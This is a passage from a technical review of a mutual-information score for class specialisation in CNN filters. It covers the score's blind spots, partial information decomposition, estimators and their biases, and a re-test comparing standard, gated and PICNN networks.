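In the binary layer, removing the filter with the highest entry reduces accuracy the least. This holds when a new classifier is fitted to the three remaining filters. Without the first filter (0.186 nats), class 8 looks the same as class 0 and class 9 the same as class 1, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. Without the last filter (0.075 nats), the classes merge into five pairs, and the best possible accuracy is 50%.

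### Where the information goes missing

Each of the score's three steps discards different information. The first step, calculating mutual information, discards the direction of the response, so no later operation on the matrix can distinguish the inverted layer from a layer of ordinary detectors. This matters for interpretation because a filter that is on for everything except planes might be detecting something the other nine classes have in common, and "plane filter" would then be a misleading name.

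Taking the maximum of each row discards the filter's information about the other classes. A filter that is on for planes and ships has entries of 0.186 for both and 0.024 for each of the other eight classes. A noisy filter that responds to about 68% of planes, and to nothing else, also has 0.186 for planes, but only 0.007 for each other class. The two filters have the same maximum, even though the first is reliable and shared between two classes and the second is unreliable and specific to one.

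The mean then discards how the values are spread over the filters, which class each value belongs to, and whether several filters detect the same class. Replacing the plane-only layer's 64 detectors with one detector for each class would leave the MIS at 0.325 but raise the best possible accuracy from 20% to 100%. Removing 63 of the 64 plane detectors would not change the MIS or the accuracy.

These losses matter when the score is used to assess modularity. The plane-only layer has no division of labour, and the binary layer divides its work by binary digit instead of by class. Their scores are at opposite ends of the table, but neither layer has a separate part for each class.

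### Redundancy and synergy

Information is redundant if several filters each provide it, as duplicate plane filters do. Filters can also provide some information only in combination.

Information is synergistic if it is available only from filters taken together. The standard example is the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose small image patches belong to two classes, "edge" and "plain". One filter is on when the left half of the patch is bright, and the other when the right half is bright. The patch is an edge if exactly one half is bright and plain if both or neither are, and all four combinations are equally common. Each filter is on for half of the edges and half of the plain patches, so by itself it carries no information about the class. Every entry in the matrix is therefore zero, and so is the MIS, even though the two filters together determine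 the class and carry ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about it.

Synergy of this kind is more useful in an earlier layer than in the last one. The final classifying step takes weighted sums of the activations, and no choice of weights can compute the exclusive-or of two on/off filters, though further filters before that step could. The binary layer does not have this problem, because weighted sums are enough to pick out the class whose pattern is nearest.

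Partial information decomposition is the formal treatment of redundancy and synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two sources have about a target into four parts: redundancy R, the unique information U₁ and U₂ of each source, and synergy S. For two filters with activations a₁ and a₂ and the class label Y, the parts must satisfy

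I(a₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(a₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(a₁, a₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

If none of the parts can be negative, these equations determine every part in the extreme cases. Two identical filters have only redundancy, and the exclusive-or pair has only synergy. In general, however, there are three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives synergy minus redundancy, S − R, but ordinary mutual information cannot determine S or R separately, as Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*.

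Williams and Beer supplied the missing definition of redundancy. For each class, they take the smallest amount of information that any source provides about it, then average over the classes. One of their examples is equivalent to a plane detector and a car detector with three equally common classes: plane, car and ship. Converted to nats, each filter carries 0.637 about the full label, and both together carry 1.099. The redundancy is 0.405 because, for every class, the less informative filter narrows the possibilities from three to two. Each filter has 0.231 of unique information. The synergy is also 0.231, because only the two filters together can establish that the image shows a ship. Even perfectly class-specific filters can therefore provide some information only in combination.

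Critics soon objected to this definition, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) recount in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. Their main example is equivalent to a small version of the binary layer, in which two independent on/off filters together identify four equally common classes. Each filter carries 0.693 nats and the pair carries 1.386. Under Williams and Beer's definition, 0.693 nats are redundant, because both filters provide the same amount of information about every class, and the other 0.693 are synergistic. The critics argue that the filters provide different information in equal amounts, so each has 0.693 nats of unique information and there is no redundancy or synergy. Others reply that the four classes could just as well be called A, B, C and D, and that nothing in the probabilities would then mark the two pieces of information as separate. The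 difference S − R is zero on both views, so the dispute is only about the individual values of S and R.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. A better definition cannot resolve all of the disagreement. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that the decomposition cannot keep all three of these basic properties of ordinary information: information is never negative, information about a combined target adds up step by step, and relabelling a variable changes nothing. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) adds a counterexample on which each of four existing measures violates at least one of three plausible requirements. Anyone who reports a layer's redundancy therefore has to state which definition they used.

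Ehrlich and colleagues applied one such definition to trained networks to measure how many neurons one has to observe at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. They call this number representational complexity. They calculate it by finding the smallest group of neurons that provides each part of the decomposition and averaging the group sizes, with more weight for larger parts. It is 1 for a layer with one detector per class, 1.46 for a binary code of ten equally common classes, like the binary layer's, and 1.89 for an exclusive-or of two neurons with eight activation levels each.

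Their main experiment used a network for handwritten digits with three successive layers of five neurons, whose activations could take only eight values. Over 20 training runs, complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. A different measure, which doesn't use partial information decomposition, showed no such decline from layer to layer in the same network. Other networks had to give their answer as a binary code instead of using one output neuron per digit, and the complexity of their hidden layers still ended up below 1.46. These networks moved away from the binary layer's arrangement even when the output required it, which is some reason to regard the binary layer as an extreme case, although five neurons are far fewer than the 64 filters in the CIFAR-10 networks.

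The small layers were necessary because the number of parts grows extremely fast with the number of sources. According to *Multivariate information measures* (2011), three sources produce 18 parts. Ehrlich and colleagues give 7,579 for five sources and more than 7.8 million for six, and they consider a full decomposition infeasible beyond five. They suggest merging neurons into groups and decomposing the information among those instead. The true complexity then lies between the value for the groups and that value times the group size. If 64 filters were merged into five groups of nearly equal size, the largest would have 13 members, so the upper limit would be 13 times the lower one.

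### Repairs

Dividing the MIS by its ceiling removes most, but not all, of the effect of the number of classes. A filter that is on for two classes reaches 57% of the ceiling with ten classes, 75% with a hundred and 82% with a thousand. For a filter that is on for five classes, the figures are 23%, 55% and 68%. With a thousand classes, narrowing the possibilities to five already provides most of the information needed to identify one, so the same amount of sharing lowers the score by a smaller fraction of the ceiling. Dividing every layer's score by the same number also leaves the order of the five layers unchanged.

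Another option is to divide each entry by the entropy of the filter's own activation. This separates the two filters with a maximum of 0.186, giving the noisy plane filter 0.75 and the filter for planes and ships 0.37. However, *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) warns that a metric normalised this way ignores lost information. A filter that responds to only one plane in ten, and to nothing else, carries 0.023 nats about planes, or 7% of the ceiling. Dividing by the filter's small entropy raises its score to 0.42, which ranks it above the filter that detects every plane and every ship.

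Counting the filters assigned to each class exposes the plane-only layer, which has 64 filters for planes and none for any other class. Liang and colleagues took this count from the gate in their gated networks. A standard network has no gate, so the count has to come from the largest entry in each row of the matrix, and shared filters cause ties. Every filter in the two-class layer ties between two classes. In the binary layer, four filters can be assigned to at most four classes, so at least six classes appear to have no filter even though the layer identifies all ten. A zero in the count therefore does not prove that the layer cannot recognise the class. The count also does not measure how strongly each filter responds.

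The whole matrix shows the spread of values, the shared filters and the neglected classes at once. Amjad and colleagues similarly suggest keeping a neuron's value on their own measure for every class, instead of only the largest, so that one can select neurons to represent all the classes. Liang and colleagues printed the matrices of their CIFAR-10 networks as images, which works for 64 filters and 10 classes, but the matrix for their ImageNet network would have 512,000 entries. The matrix doesn't show the direction of the response, but a plus or minus sign next to each entry would show whether the filter's mean activation is higher or lower for that class, with almost no extra computation.

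However, even the full matrix treats each filter separately. Suppose two filters each respond to half of all planes and to nothing else. Their rows in the matrix are the same whether they respond to the same half or to opposite halves, with an entry of 0.129 nats under plane. If they respond to the same half, together they still provide only 0.129 nats, so one is redundant. If they respond to opposite halves, together they identify every plane and provide 0.325 nats.

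Joint information distinguishes these two cases and separates the plane-only layer from the layers that identify every class. It does not measure specialisation, since the half-idle, binary and inverted layers all have the full 2.303 nats. A more basic problem is that a real network with continuous activations almost always gives different images different activations, as Ehrlich and colleagues explain. A whole layer's activations therefore identify the image, and with it the label. The joint information would then be 2.303 nats for both CIFAR-10 networks, regardless of how their filters work. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this by restricting activations to a few levels during both training and measurement.

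For the last convolutional layer, accuracy is a simpler check on whether the layer covers all the classes. Both CIFAR-10 networks classified about 92% of the test images correctly, which would be impossible if their last layers resembled the plane-only layer. But accuracy cannot show whether filters duplicate each other, so checking for that requires joint information for small groups of filters, or ablation.

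Work on disentangled representations takes a different approach, reporting several scores instead of one. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) uses three, each between 0 and 1. They measure whether each variable in the representation describes only one property (modularity), whether few variables describe each property (compactness), and whether all the properties can be recovered from the representation (explicitness). "Modularity" here refers to single variables, not to parts of a network that do separate jobs. In one test, *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, gradually mixed the variables of a perfect representation without losing any information. The explicitness scores stayed high, as they should, while most of the information-based modularity and compactness scores fell.

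The same separation would help with the constructed layers, because the plane-only layer would score high on modularity and low on explicitness, and the binary layer would do the reverse. The method does not transfer directly, though, because researchers usually define these scores for properties that vary independently, such as colour and position. One-vs-rest labels are not independent, since an image in the plane class cannot also belong to another class.

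### Where the score is useful

Computing the MIS takes little computing time. The images pass through the network only once, without retraining or ablation, and a layer with 64 filters and ten classes needs 640 entries. Amjad and colleagues found that the computing time for their comparable measures grows in proportion to the number of images.

The MIS's invariance to rescaling is also an advantage. Doubling a last-layer filter's activations and halving the weights that the final step gives them leaves both the network's answers and the MIS unchanged.

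The score is therefore suited to comparing the same layer in two networks, if the classes and the sampling of images are the same. Liang and colleagues used it this way on CIFAR-10. Comparing different layers of one network is riskier. Amjad and colleagues advise against it because their own measures tend to be higher in deeper layers, but neurons with low values in an early layer may still supply general features that later layers need.

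A layer's average score is most informative about its individual filters when it is close to the ceiling, because no filter can exceed the ceiling to compensate for a weak one. If a layer reaches 95% of the ceiling, at most a tenth of its filters can be below half of it. An average in the middle of the range limits the individual filters much less. The gated CIFAR-10 network reached 49% of its ceiling, so anywhere from none to almost half of the layer's filters could be perfect detectors.

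## Estimating the information from a sample of images

The constructed layers had known behaviour, so formulas gave their mutual information exactly. For a trained network, researchers have only a sample of images, each with an activation and a label. They can count how many images are planes, but counting how often each activation occurs doesn't help, because almost every image has a different one.

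Liang and colleagues used scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*, which estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points. Its method comes from *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) and is designed for one categorical and one continuous variable.

### The nearest-neighbour estimator

Ross's method compares the density of plane images around an activation with the density of all images there. If planes make up a larger share of the images near the activation than of the whole sample, the activation is evidence for a plane.

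For each image i, the method finds the k-th nearest image with the same label, where distance is the difference in activation. It then counts m_i, the number of images with any label that are no further away, including that k-th neighbour but not image i itself. If N_i of the N images have the same label as image i, the estimate is

I = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(N_i)⟩ − ⟨ψ(m_i)⟩

where the angle brackets are averages over all images. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm except for small numbers (ψ(4) is 1.256, ln 4 is 1.386), and it corrects for the error of working with small counts. With logarithms in its place, each image would contribute ln[(k/m_i) / (N_i/N)], which compares the label's share of the neighbourhood with its share of the sample.

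Here are eight invented images, half of them planes, with k = 3:

| Activation | Label | Distance to third neighbour with same label | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | other | 1.1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | other | 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | other | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | plane | 1.1 | 7 |
| 1.2 | other | 1.1 | 7 |
| 1.5 | plane | 0.6 | 4 |
| 1.6 | plane | 0.7 | 4 |
| 2.0 | plane | 1.1 | 4 |

The other three planes are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 away from the plane at 1.5. One non-plane image, at 1.2, is also within 0.6 of it, so m is 4. The plane at 0.9 has images of other classes near it, and the search must include all seven other images to find three planes, so m is 7. The average of ψ(m) is 1.4103, and the estimate is 2.0156 + 0.9228 − 1.2561 − 1.4103 = 0.272 nats.

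If the planes had all been well above the other images, every m would have been 3, the lowest possible value, and the estimate would have been 0.760 nats, which is more than the label's entropy of 0.693. The excess is about 1/(2N), so it is large for eight images but only 0.0005 nats for a thousand. The estimate cannot exceed the entropy of the label in the sample by more than this, so estimation error cannot explain why the ImageNet scores are so far above their ceiling.

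A larger k reduces random error but blurs together activations that are further apart. Ross recommends a low whole number and found that 3, scikit-learn's default, works well. In scikit-learn's source code (*_mutual_info.py*, version 1.7.2, released after the 2020 study), the function divides the activations by their standard deviation, which leaves each activation's nearest neighbours unchanged, and adds a tiny amount of random noise. It replaces a negative estimate with zero and returns the result in nats.

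### Splitting activations into bins

The older approach divides the activations into bins and treats each bin as a category, so the information can again be computed by counting images. The result depends on the number of bins. With equal numbers of images per bin, the eight images above give 0.131 nats for two bins, 0.347 for four and 0.693 for eight. With one image per bin, the bin determines the label, so even a useless filter would reach the maximum.

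Ross compared the two approaches on artificial data with known mutual information. Binning overestimated the information when the bins were small and underestimated it when they were large. The best bin size was about 100 points for one kind of dataset and 600 for another, although both had 10,000 points and the same label frequencies. A researcher therefore cannot choose the bin size from the sample size alone. Some methods choose the bins from the data, and *A Conditional Mutual Information Estimator for Mixed Data* describes them as very precise but computationally demanding in many dimensions, which hardly matters for a single activation. The nearest-neighbour approach also adapts to the data, since its neighbourhoods are narrow where images are dense and wide where they are sparse.

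Amjad and colleagues used only two bins. Many of their networks had ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, and for these they split the outputs at zero, so the bins mean "off" and "on". Finer bins hardly changed the ranking of neurons. In one network without ReLU units, though, class selectivity rose from one layer to the next when measured with four bins, but the rise did not show up with two.

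A split at zero suits single neurons better than averaged feature maps. The average of a feature map is zero only if the filter is off at every position, so a faint response in one corner counts as "on". All eight activations in the example are above zero, so the split gives an estimate of zero information. The estimate would also be zero for a filter with an activation of 2.0 for every plane and 0.1 for all other images, although this filter detects planes perfectly.

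The advantage of having few bins is a small bias, as Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, makes precise. For r bins, s label values and n images, simple counting overestimates the mutual information by about

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n)

One can subtract this bias, and Bâ proves that doing so does not increase the random error in large samples. A one-vs-rest label has two values, so with 1,000 images the bias is 0.0005 nats for two bins and 0.0095 nats for twenty. The larger bias is 3% of the maximum possible information for ten classes, but exceeds the maximum for a thousand.

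The bias grows quickly as the two variables take more values. De Paolis and colleagues compared 47 clusters with 47 texture classes using 5,640 images, for which the formula gives a bias of roughly 0.19 nats, or 0.27 bits. They corrected their estimates with a more elaborate method called NSB.

### Identical activations

A class-specific filter may have an activation of exactly zero for many images. Nearest-neighbour methods assume that no two values are the same, so the estimate would fail badly without the added noise. For example, if a filter has an activation of exactly 1 for the 100 planes in a sample of 1,000 images and 0 for the rest, each image's third-nearest neighbour is at distance zero. The code would then count all the images with the same activation, 900 of them in the larger group. The formula would give −5.33 nats, and the function would report zero even though the filter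 detects planes perfectly.

The noise prevents this by putting the identical images in a random order. It is about 10⁻¹⁰ of a standard deviation, so it cannot mix the two groups, and the estimate becomes the correct 0.326 nats. The noise also makes the result vary slightly from run to run unless the researcher fixes the random seed.

If a filter is off for every image, its activations consist only of noise. Its true information is zero, but its estimates scatter around zero like those of any other uninformative filter. Such filters may be common. Amjad and colleagues counted only about 70 active neurons in one 250-neuron layer of their CIFAR-10 networks.

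### Small samples and rare classes

An example in the scikit-learn documentation shows how large the scatter can be. It applies a related function, which handles two continuous variables, to 50 data points with three features, only one of which affects the target. The estimates for the two irrelevant features are 0.117 and 0.029 nats, although their true mutual information with the target is zero.

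For one-vs-rest labels, the number of images in the class matters as much as the total. A thousand CIFAR-10 images include about 100 planes, but 2,000 ImageNet images include only two per class on average. In a random sample of 2,000, about 41% of the ImageNet classes would have one image or none. The function ignores a label that occurs only once, so every entry for those classes would be zero, however good the filters are.

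Another 27% of the classes, or about 270, would have exactly two images, and their estimates would depend on the distance between those two. If a useless filter happens to give the two images such similar activations that each is the other's seventh-nearest neighbour, the estimate for that class is about 0.0047 nats, or 60% of the ceiling. This is more likely than not to happen in at least one of these classes, and the MIS would select that class.

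This matters if the reported ImageNet scores are fractions of the maximum possible value. Liang and colleagues do not report how many images they sampled. If the number was small, a layer of useless filters could have had similar scores.

### The largest of many noisy estimates

Taking the largest entry in each row creates a bias even if the individual entries have none. Suppose an uninformative filter's ten estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. Replacing negative values with zero raises the average entry to 0.004 nats. The largest of ten independent estimates averages 0.015 nats, and the largest of a thousand averages 0.032. Averaging over 64 filters does not remove this bias, because it has the same direction for every filter.

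With two bins, the uncorrected estimate for a filter that carries no class information averages 1/(2n), and the largest of ten such estimates averages about 3.8/(2n). Subtracting Bâ's correction of 1/(2n) from each estimate still leaves the largest averaging about 2.8/(2n).

The bias is smaller for a filter that is much more informative about one class than about the others. If its true values are 0.20 nats for planes and 0.01 for every other class, noise of 0.01 will almost never change which entry is largest, so the largest estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. If a filter is equally informative about all ten classes, like the earlier five-class filter, the largest estimate will nearly always be too high. Estimation noise therefore tends to raise the score of a standard network more than that of a gated one. This would have made the gap between the two CIFAR-10 networks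 look smaller, so the bias probably doesn't explain the gap.

### A baseline from shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels shows how high a layer would score if its filters were unrelated to class. The researcher keeps the activations, randomly reassigns the class labels among the images, and computes the MIS again. This removes any real relation between activation and class but keeps the number of images, the class sizes, the repeated zeros and the choice of the largest entry. Repeating the shuffle, for example 100 times, gives an average and a spread. It is best to shuffle the full class labels once per repetition, rather than each one-vs-rest label separately, so that every image still belongs to exactly one class.

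If all activations differ, the estimates from Ross's formula average exactly zero over all possible shuffles, because the average of ψ(m_i) cancels the other terms. A positive baseline therefore comes entirely from replacing negative values with zero and taking the largest entry.

With the invented noise of 0.01 nats, the baseline for ten classes would be about 0.015. A layer that scored 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from a useless one, but the standard CIFAR-10 network's 0.1119 would be far above the baseline. Liang and colleagues don't give a baseline. Several thousand images would probably have kept it low on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it could be a large share of the ceiling.

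Subtracting the baseline from the score would usually overcorrect, since this bias is smaller for filters that respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. It is better to use the baseline as the zero point of the scale and the ceiling as the top.

### Recent work on reliability

Much recent research on estimating mutual information concerns harder problems than estimating it for a single activation. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, consider bias that depends on the sample size to be the main practical problem, and their remedy also works for a single activation. They divide the data into two, three or more equal parts, repeat the estimate on each part, and plot the results against the number of parts. If the estimates stay level, the sample is large enough. If they follow a straight line, the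 line can be extended to estimate the value for unlimited data. If they curve strongly, the estimate is unreliable.

This check works better on single entries of the matrix than on the MIS itself. The random error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and so does the bias from taking the largest entry. A plot of the MIS against the number of parts may therefore curve even when the individual estimates are sound.

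Other recent studies examine the KSG estimator, on which Ross based his own. KSG applies to two continuous variables and becomes inaccurate when they share a lot of information. In one test with 10,000 samples, from *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), its error was 0.02 when the true mutual information was 1, 0.15 when it was 5, and 6.12 when it was 10.

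Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, explain the pattern for normally distributed data. The estimate has an upper limit that grows only with the logarithm of the sample size n. Even below that limit, the estimate can be biased if n is not much larger than e^I, where I is the true information in nats. In scikit-learn's example, the estimate for the one relevant feature is 2.645 nats, almost exactly the maximum of 2.646 for 50 points and three neighbours, while the true value is far higher.

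This failure should not affect the MIS, because a yes-or-no label carries at most 0.693 nats. That means e^I is at most 2, and any reasonable sample is hundreds of times larger.

There is also little reason to replace the nearest-neighbour method with a neural network trained to estimate information. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that simpler methods perform well in low dimensions. *MIST* (2025) found that most of the recent estimators it tested struggled to beat KSG on small samples, although the new estimator it proposes clearly beat KSG.

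Neural estimators become useful when the variable has many dimensions, for example if a researcher wants the joint information of all 64 filters. According to Abdelaleem and colleagues, traditional methods need exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows. If ten intervals are enough to describe one activation, 64 activations have 10⁶⁴ combinations of intervals. Neural estimators can work with far fewer samples, but only if a few underlying variables account for the relation and the estimating network is flexible enough to represent them, neither of which matters for a single activation.

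## A second group's results with the same score

All six scores that Liang and colleagues published came from their own networks, and the two for ImageNet cannot be right as reported. In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) computed the MIS for more than 50 trained networks, including some with new versions of the class-specific gate. For most of these networks, they also measured how well the network classifies with and without the filters for each class. Their main aim was to test their own training method, PICNN, short for "pathway towards interpretable convolutional neural networks".

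### The second pathway

PICNN, like the gate, is meant to make each filter in a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, serve a single class. Every training image passes through two pathways. The discrimination pathway is the ordinary network, in which all the feature maps go to the classifier. The interpretation pathway uses the same classifier but sets every map to zero except those from one class's group of filters.

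The groups come from a table of probabilities, with a row for each class and a column for each filter. Training adjusts the table along with the network's weights. For each image, a separate random draw decides whether each filter joins the group. Suppose the plane row for four filters reads 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The first filter joins the plane group nine times in ten, and the third joins half the time. If an image produces activations of 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, and the draws select the first and third filters, the interpretation pathway passes on 2.0, 0, 0.4 and 0. The gate would instead multiply each activation by a fraction, so a half-open filter would always contribute half its response.

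Random draws are an obstacle to gradient descent, because a tiny change in a probability usually leaves the outcome of the draw unchanged. Guo and colleagues get round this by writing the outcome as

z = p + η

where p is the probability, and η is 1 − p if the filter joins the group and −p if it does not. The value of z is therefore always 1 or 0. Training treats η as a constant, so any pressure to raise or lower z acts directly on p. If the network would classify planes better with the third filter in the group, that filter's probability rises.

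When Guo and colleagues used the true label to choose the row of the table, as in the 2020 gate, the loss of the interpretation pathway quickly fell to zero because the choice of group revealed the label. The discrimination pathway was training at the same time, so an ordinary pathway does not always prevent this leak.

They address this with a pseudo-label, a class drawn at random from the probabilities the discrimination pathway has just predicted. If that pathway gives an image a 70% chance of being a plane, 20% of being a ship and 10% of being a truck, the interpretation pathway uses the plane row 70% of the time. Early in training, the pseudo-label is often wrong, so the classifier cannot rely on it. As the network improves, the pseudo-label matches the true label more often.

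The full loss is

L = L_dis + λ L_int

where the two terms are the classification losses of the discrimination and interpretation pathways, and λ sets the weight of the second. Guo and colleagues used λ = 2. The formula has no counterpart to the gate's sparsity penalty, so it sets no target for how many filters a class should receive.

### Four measures of each network

Guo and colleagues report four figures for each network:

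- ordinary accuracy, with all the filters;
- group-only accuracy, with just the filters of one class's group;
- accuracy without the group, with all the other filters;
- the MIS.

In the second and third measures, the group depends on the class of the image. A plane picture goes through the network with or without the plane filters, and a cat picture with or without the cat filters. Accuracy without the group therefore does not show whether the network still recognises cats after losing its plane filters. It can also fall below guessing. A vision transformer, a network without the usual convolutional design, had an ordinary accuracy of 0.802 on CIFAR-10 after PICNN training and 0.039 without the group, where guessing would give 0.1. Removing the plane filters seems to have stopped the network from answering "plane" while leaving it able to give the other answers.

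Group-only accuracy is harder to interpret, because the choice of group can still reveal information about the class. Guo and colleagues expect it to be lower than ordinary accuracy in every case. It would not necessarily be lower if the true label determined the group, so the network's own first prediction probably does. If so, a high group-only accuracy may partly reflect that first prediction.

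Guo and colleagues cite the 2020 definition of the MIS. They repeat its description of the second variable as the "prediction" on classes, although their symbol stands for the true label. They do not name an estimator. All their scores on balanced datasets lie below the ceiling, as the one-vs-rest definition requires.

The main comparison used ResNet-18, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet and training for 200 epochs. For CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues gave the target layer 128 filters, and they computed every measure on the test images. These are the results, with the share of the 0.325-nat ceiling added:

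| Network (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Ordinary accuracy | Group-only accuracy | Accuracy without the group | MIS (nats) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.952 | 0.588 | 0.950 | 0.191 | 59% |
| Gated | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.659 | 0.132 | 41% |
| Compositional | 0.955 | n/a | n/a | 0.067 | 21% |
| PICNN | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.333 | 0.243 | 75% |

PICNN raised the MIS by 27% over the standard network with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Removing the group of filters lowered PICNN's accuracy by 62 percentage points and the standard network's by 0.2 points.

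The compositional network is an earlier design that groups filters by the object part or image region they respond to, instead of by class. It had the lowest MIS and the highest ordinary accuracy of the four. Guo and colleagues did not test it with and without groups, because its filters are not meant to be class-specific. The MIS detects specialisation only if it follows the class labels, so the network's filters could be well organised despite its low score. Wheel filters, for example, could form a well-defined group that serves both cars and trucks.

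### The gated network falls behind the standard one

In 2020, the gated network had a higher MIS than the standard network on CIFAR-10, at 0.1603 against 0.1119. In the new comparison, it scored lower than the standard network on all three datasets, which were CIFAR-10, the PASCAL animals and STL-10 (ten classes of photographs, with only 5,000 training images).

| Dataset | MIS, standard | MIS, gated | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, gated | Points lost without the group, standard | Points lost without the group, gated |
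|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.952 | 0.830 | 0.2 | 17.1 |
| PASCAL animals | 0.203 | 0.148 | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| STL-10 | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.1 | 18.9 |

The gated network's accuracy of 0.830 on CIFAR-10 suggests that its training went badly, since Liang and colleagues had reached 0.9192 with a smaller network and no pretraining. Poor accuracy alone could account for most of its lower MIS there. Suppose that a plane filter is on for a tenth of all images and makes mistakes at the same rate as its network. In the standard network, it would be on for 95.2% of planes and carry 0.276 nats of information about whether an image shows a plane. In the gated network, it would be on for 83.0% of planes and carry 0.195 nats, or 29% less. This model is crude, but its result is close to the measured difference in MIS, which was 31%.

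Differences in accuracy cannot explain the gated network's lower MIS on the other two datasets. On the PASCAL animals, the two networks differed in accuracy by only 0.1 points, yet the gated network's MIS was 27% lower. On STL-10, they differed by 0.7 points, and its MIS was 22% lower.

Pretraining is another difference from the 2020 experiments, in which the CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights. A network that already has useful general filters might be harder to divide by class. But Liang and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights for the PASCAL animals, and their gated network still had the higher MIS. They kept most of that network fixed, which may have changed how the gate worked, so the effect of pretraining could depend on which layers are trained.

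The architecture and the number of filters also differ, and architecture has a large effect on the score. Among the ten standard networks that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the MIS ranged from 0.066 for the vision transformer to 0.208 for MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy, 0.952 and 0.951, but scored 0.191 and 0.115. Both gaps are larger than the 0.0484 nats that the gate added in 2020. The new standard ResNet-18 also scored higher than the gated network from 2020.

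The gate also has its own settings, such as the limit on its total and the share of epochs that use the gated path. Guo and colleagues do not report the settings they used or any repeated runs. The instructions with their released code include commands for the standard network and PICNN, but not for the gated network. PICNN trains its two pathways together, and it is unclear whether the re-test of the gate kept the alternating schedule from 2020.

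The published results don't settle which of these differences caused the reversal. They do show that gated training does not reliably raise the MIS.

The re-test results also conflict on how specialised the gated networks were. Their MIS was lower than the standard networks', but removing a class's filters reduced their accuracy much more. Guo and colleagues also checked the PASCAL animals visually, using a technique that highlights the image regions a set of filters relies on. In the PICNN network, a class's own filters highlighted the animal, while the other filters mostly highlighted background such as meadow and road. In the standard and gated networks, they saw no significant difference between the two sets.

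### Random groups are a weak baseline

A standard network has no learned groups to remove, so Guo and colleagues filled its table of probabilities with random values and drew the groups from that table. This makes standard networks look entangled whether or not they are.

In a layer of 128 perfect detectors, about 13 for each of ten classes, a random group of 13 filters would contain one or two plane detectors on average. Removing the group would leave 11 or 12 others that recognise planes just as well, so accuracy would barely change, although the layer is as specialised as a layer can be. The standard ResNet-18's accuracy of 0.950 without the group is therefore no evidence that its filters are entangled. *PICNN* selects the baseline's filters without using the class, whereas the 2020 ablation of a standard network at least selected filters with high activation for planes.

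Group sizes may also differ, and the results tables do not give them. In the standard ResNet-18, the random groups alone reached 0.588, while the remaining filters reached 0.950. Two random halves of a layer should perform about equally well, so the random groups must have been much smaller than half a layer. If PICNN's learned groups were larger, removing more filters caused some of its loss of accuracy.

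Guo and colleagues' tables contain 24 pairs of standard and PICNN networks with the same architecture and dataset. PICNN has the higher MIS in 23 of them. Removing the group also lowers accuracy more for PICNN in 23 pairs. The MIS and ablation appear to agree very well, but with random groups as the baseline, the ablation result would be likely even if PICNN had only a modest effect on the filters.

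Guo and colleagues ran a more convincing test, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with values of λ from 0 to 10. As λ rose, accuracy without the group fell steadily and the MIS rose, with some fluctuation, while ordinary accuracy stayed level. The trend among the positive values is the informative part, because all of those networks had learned groups, whereas λ = 0 is the standard network with random groups.

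### Where the score and ablation disagree

Three comparisons show the two measures coming apart:

| Comparison | Network | MIS (nats) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PICNN with Gumbel-Softmax | 0.240 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| | PICNN as published | 0.243 | 0.951 | 0.333 |
| VGG-11, STL-10 | Standard | 0.142 | 0.702 | 0.697 |
| | PICNN | 0.131 | 0.716 | 0.316 |
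| DenseNet-121, PASCAL animals | Standard | 0.148 | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| | PICNN | 0.229 | 0.917 | 0.763 |

The first pair is the most informative because it doesn't involve the random baseline. Both networks learned their groups, and they differ only in how training selects them. One uses Gumbel-Softmax, an established method that makes a choice between options trainable by adding random noise and then approximating the selection of the largest value. This network had almost the same MIS, ordinary accuracy and group-only accuracy (0.946 against 0.948) as the published version. But removing the class's group lowered accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 62 for the published version.

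The MIS does not depend on how the filters are grouped, which could explain the result. For example, two identical layers could each have 13 perfect plane detectors. In the first, the plane group contains all 13. In the second, it contains eight, and the other five belong to no group. Both layers have the same MIS, and in both the plane group is enough to recognise planes. Removing the group leaves no plane detectors in the first layer but five in the second. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximation in Gumbel-Softmax, but don't examine which filters ended up in which group.

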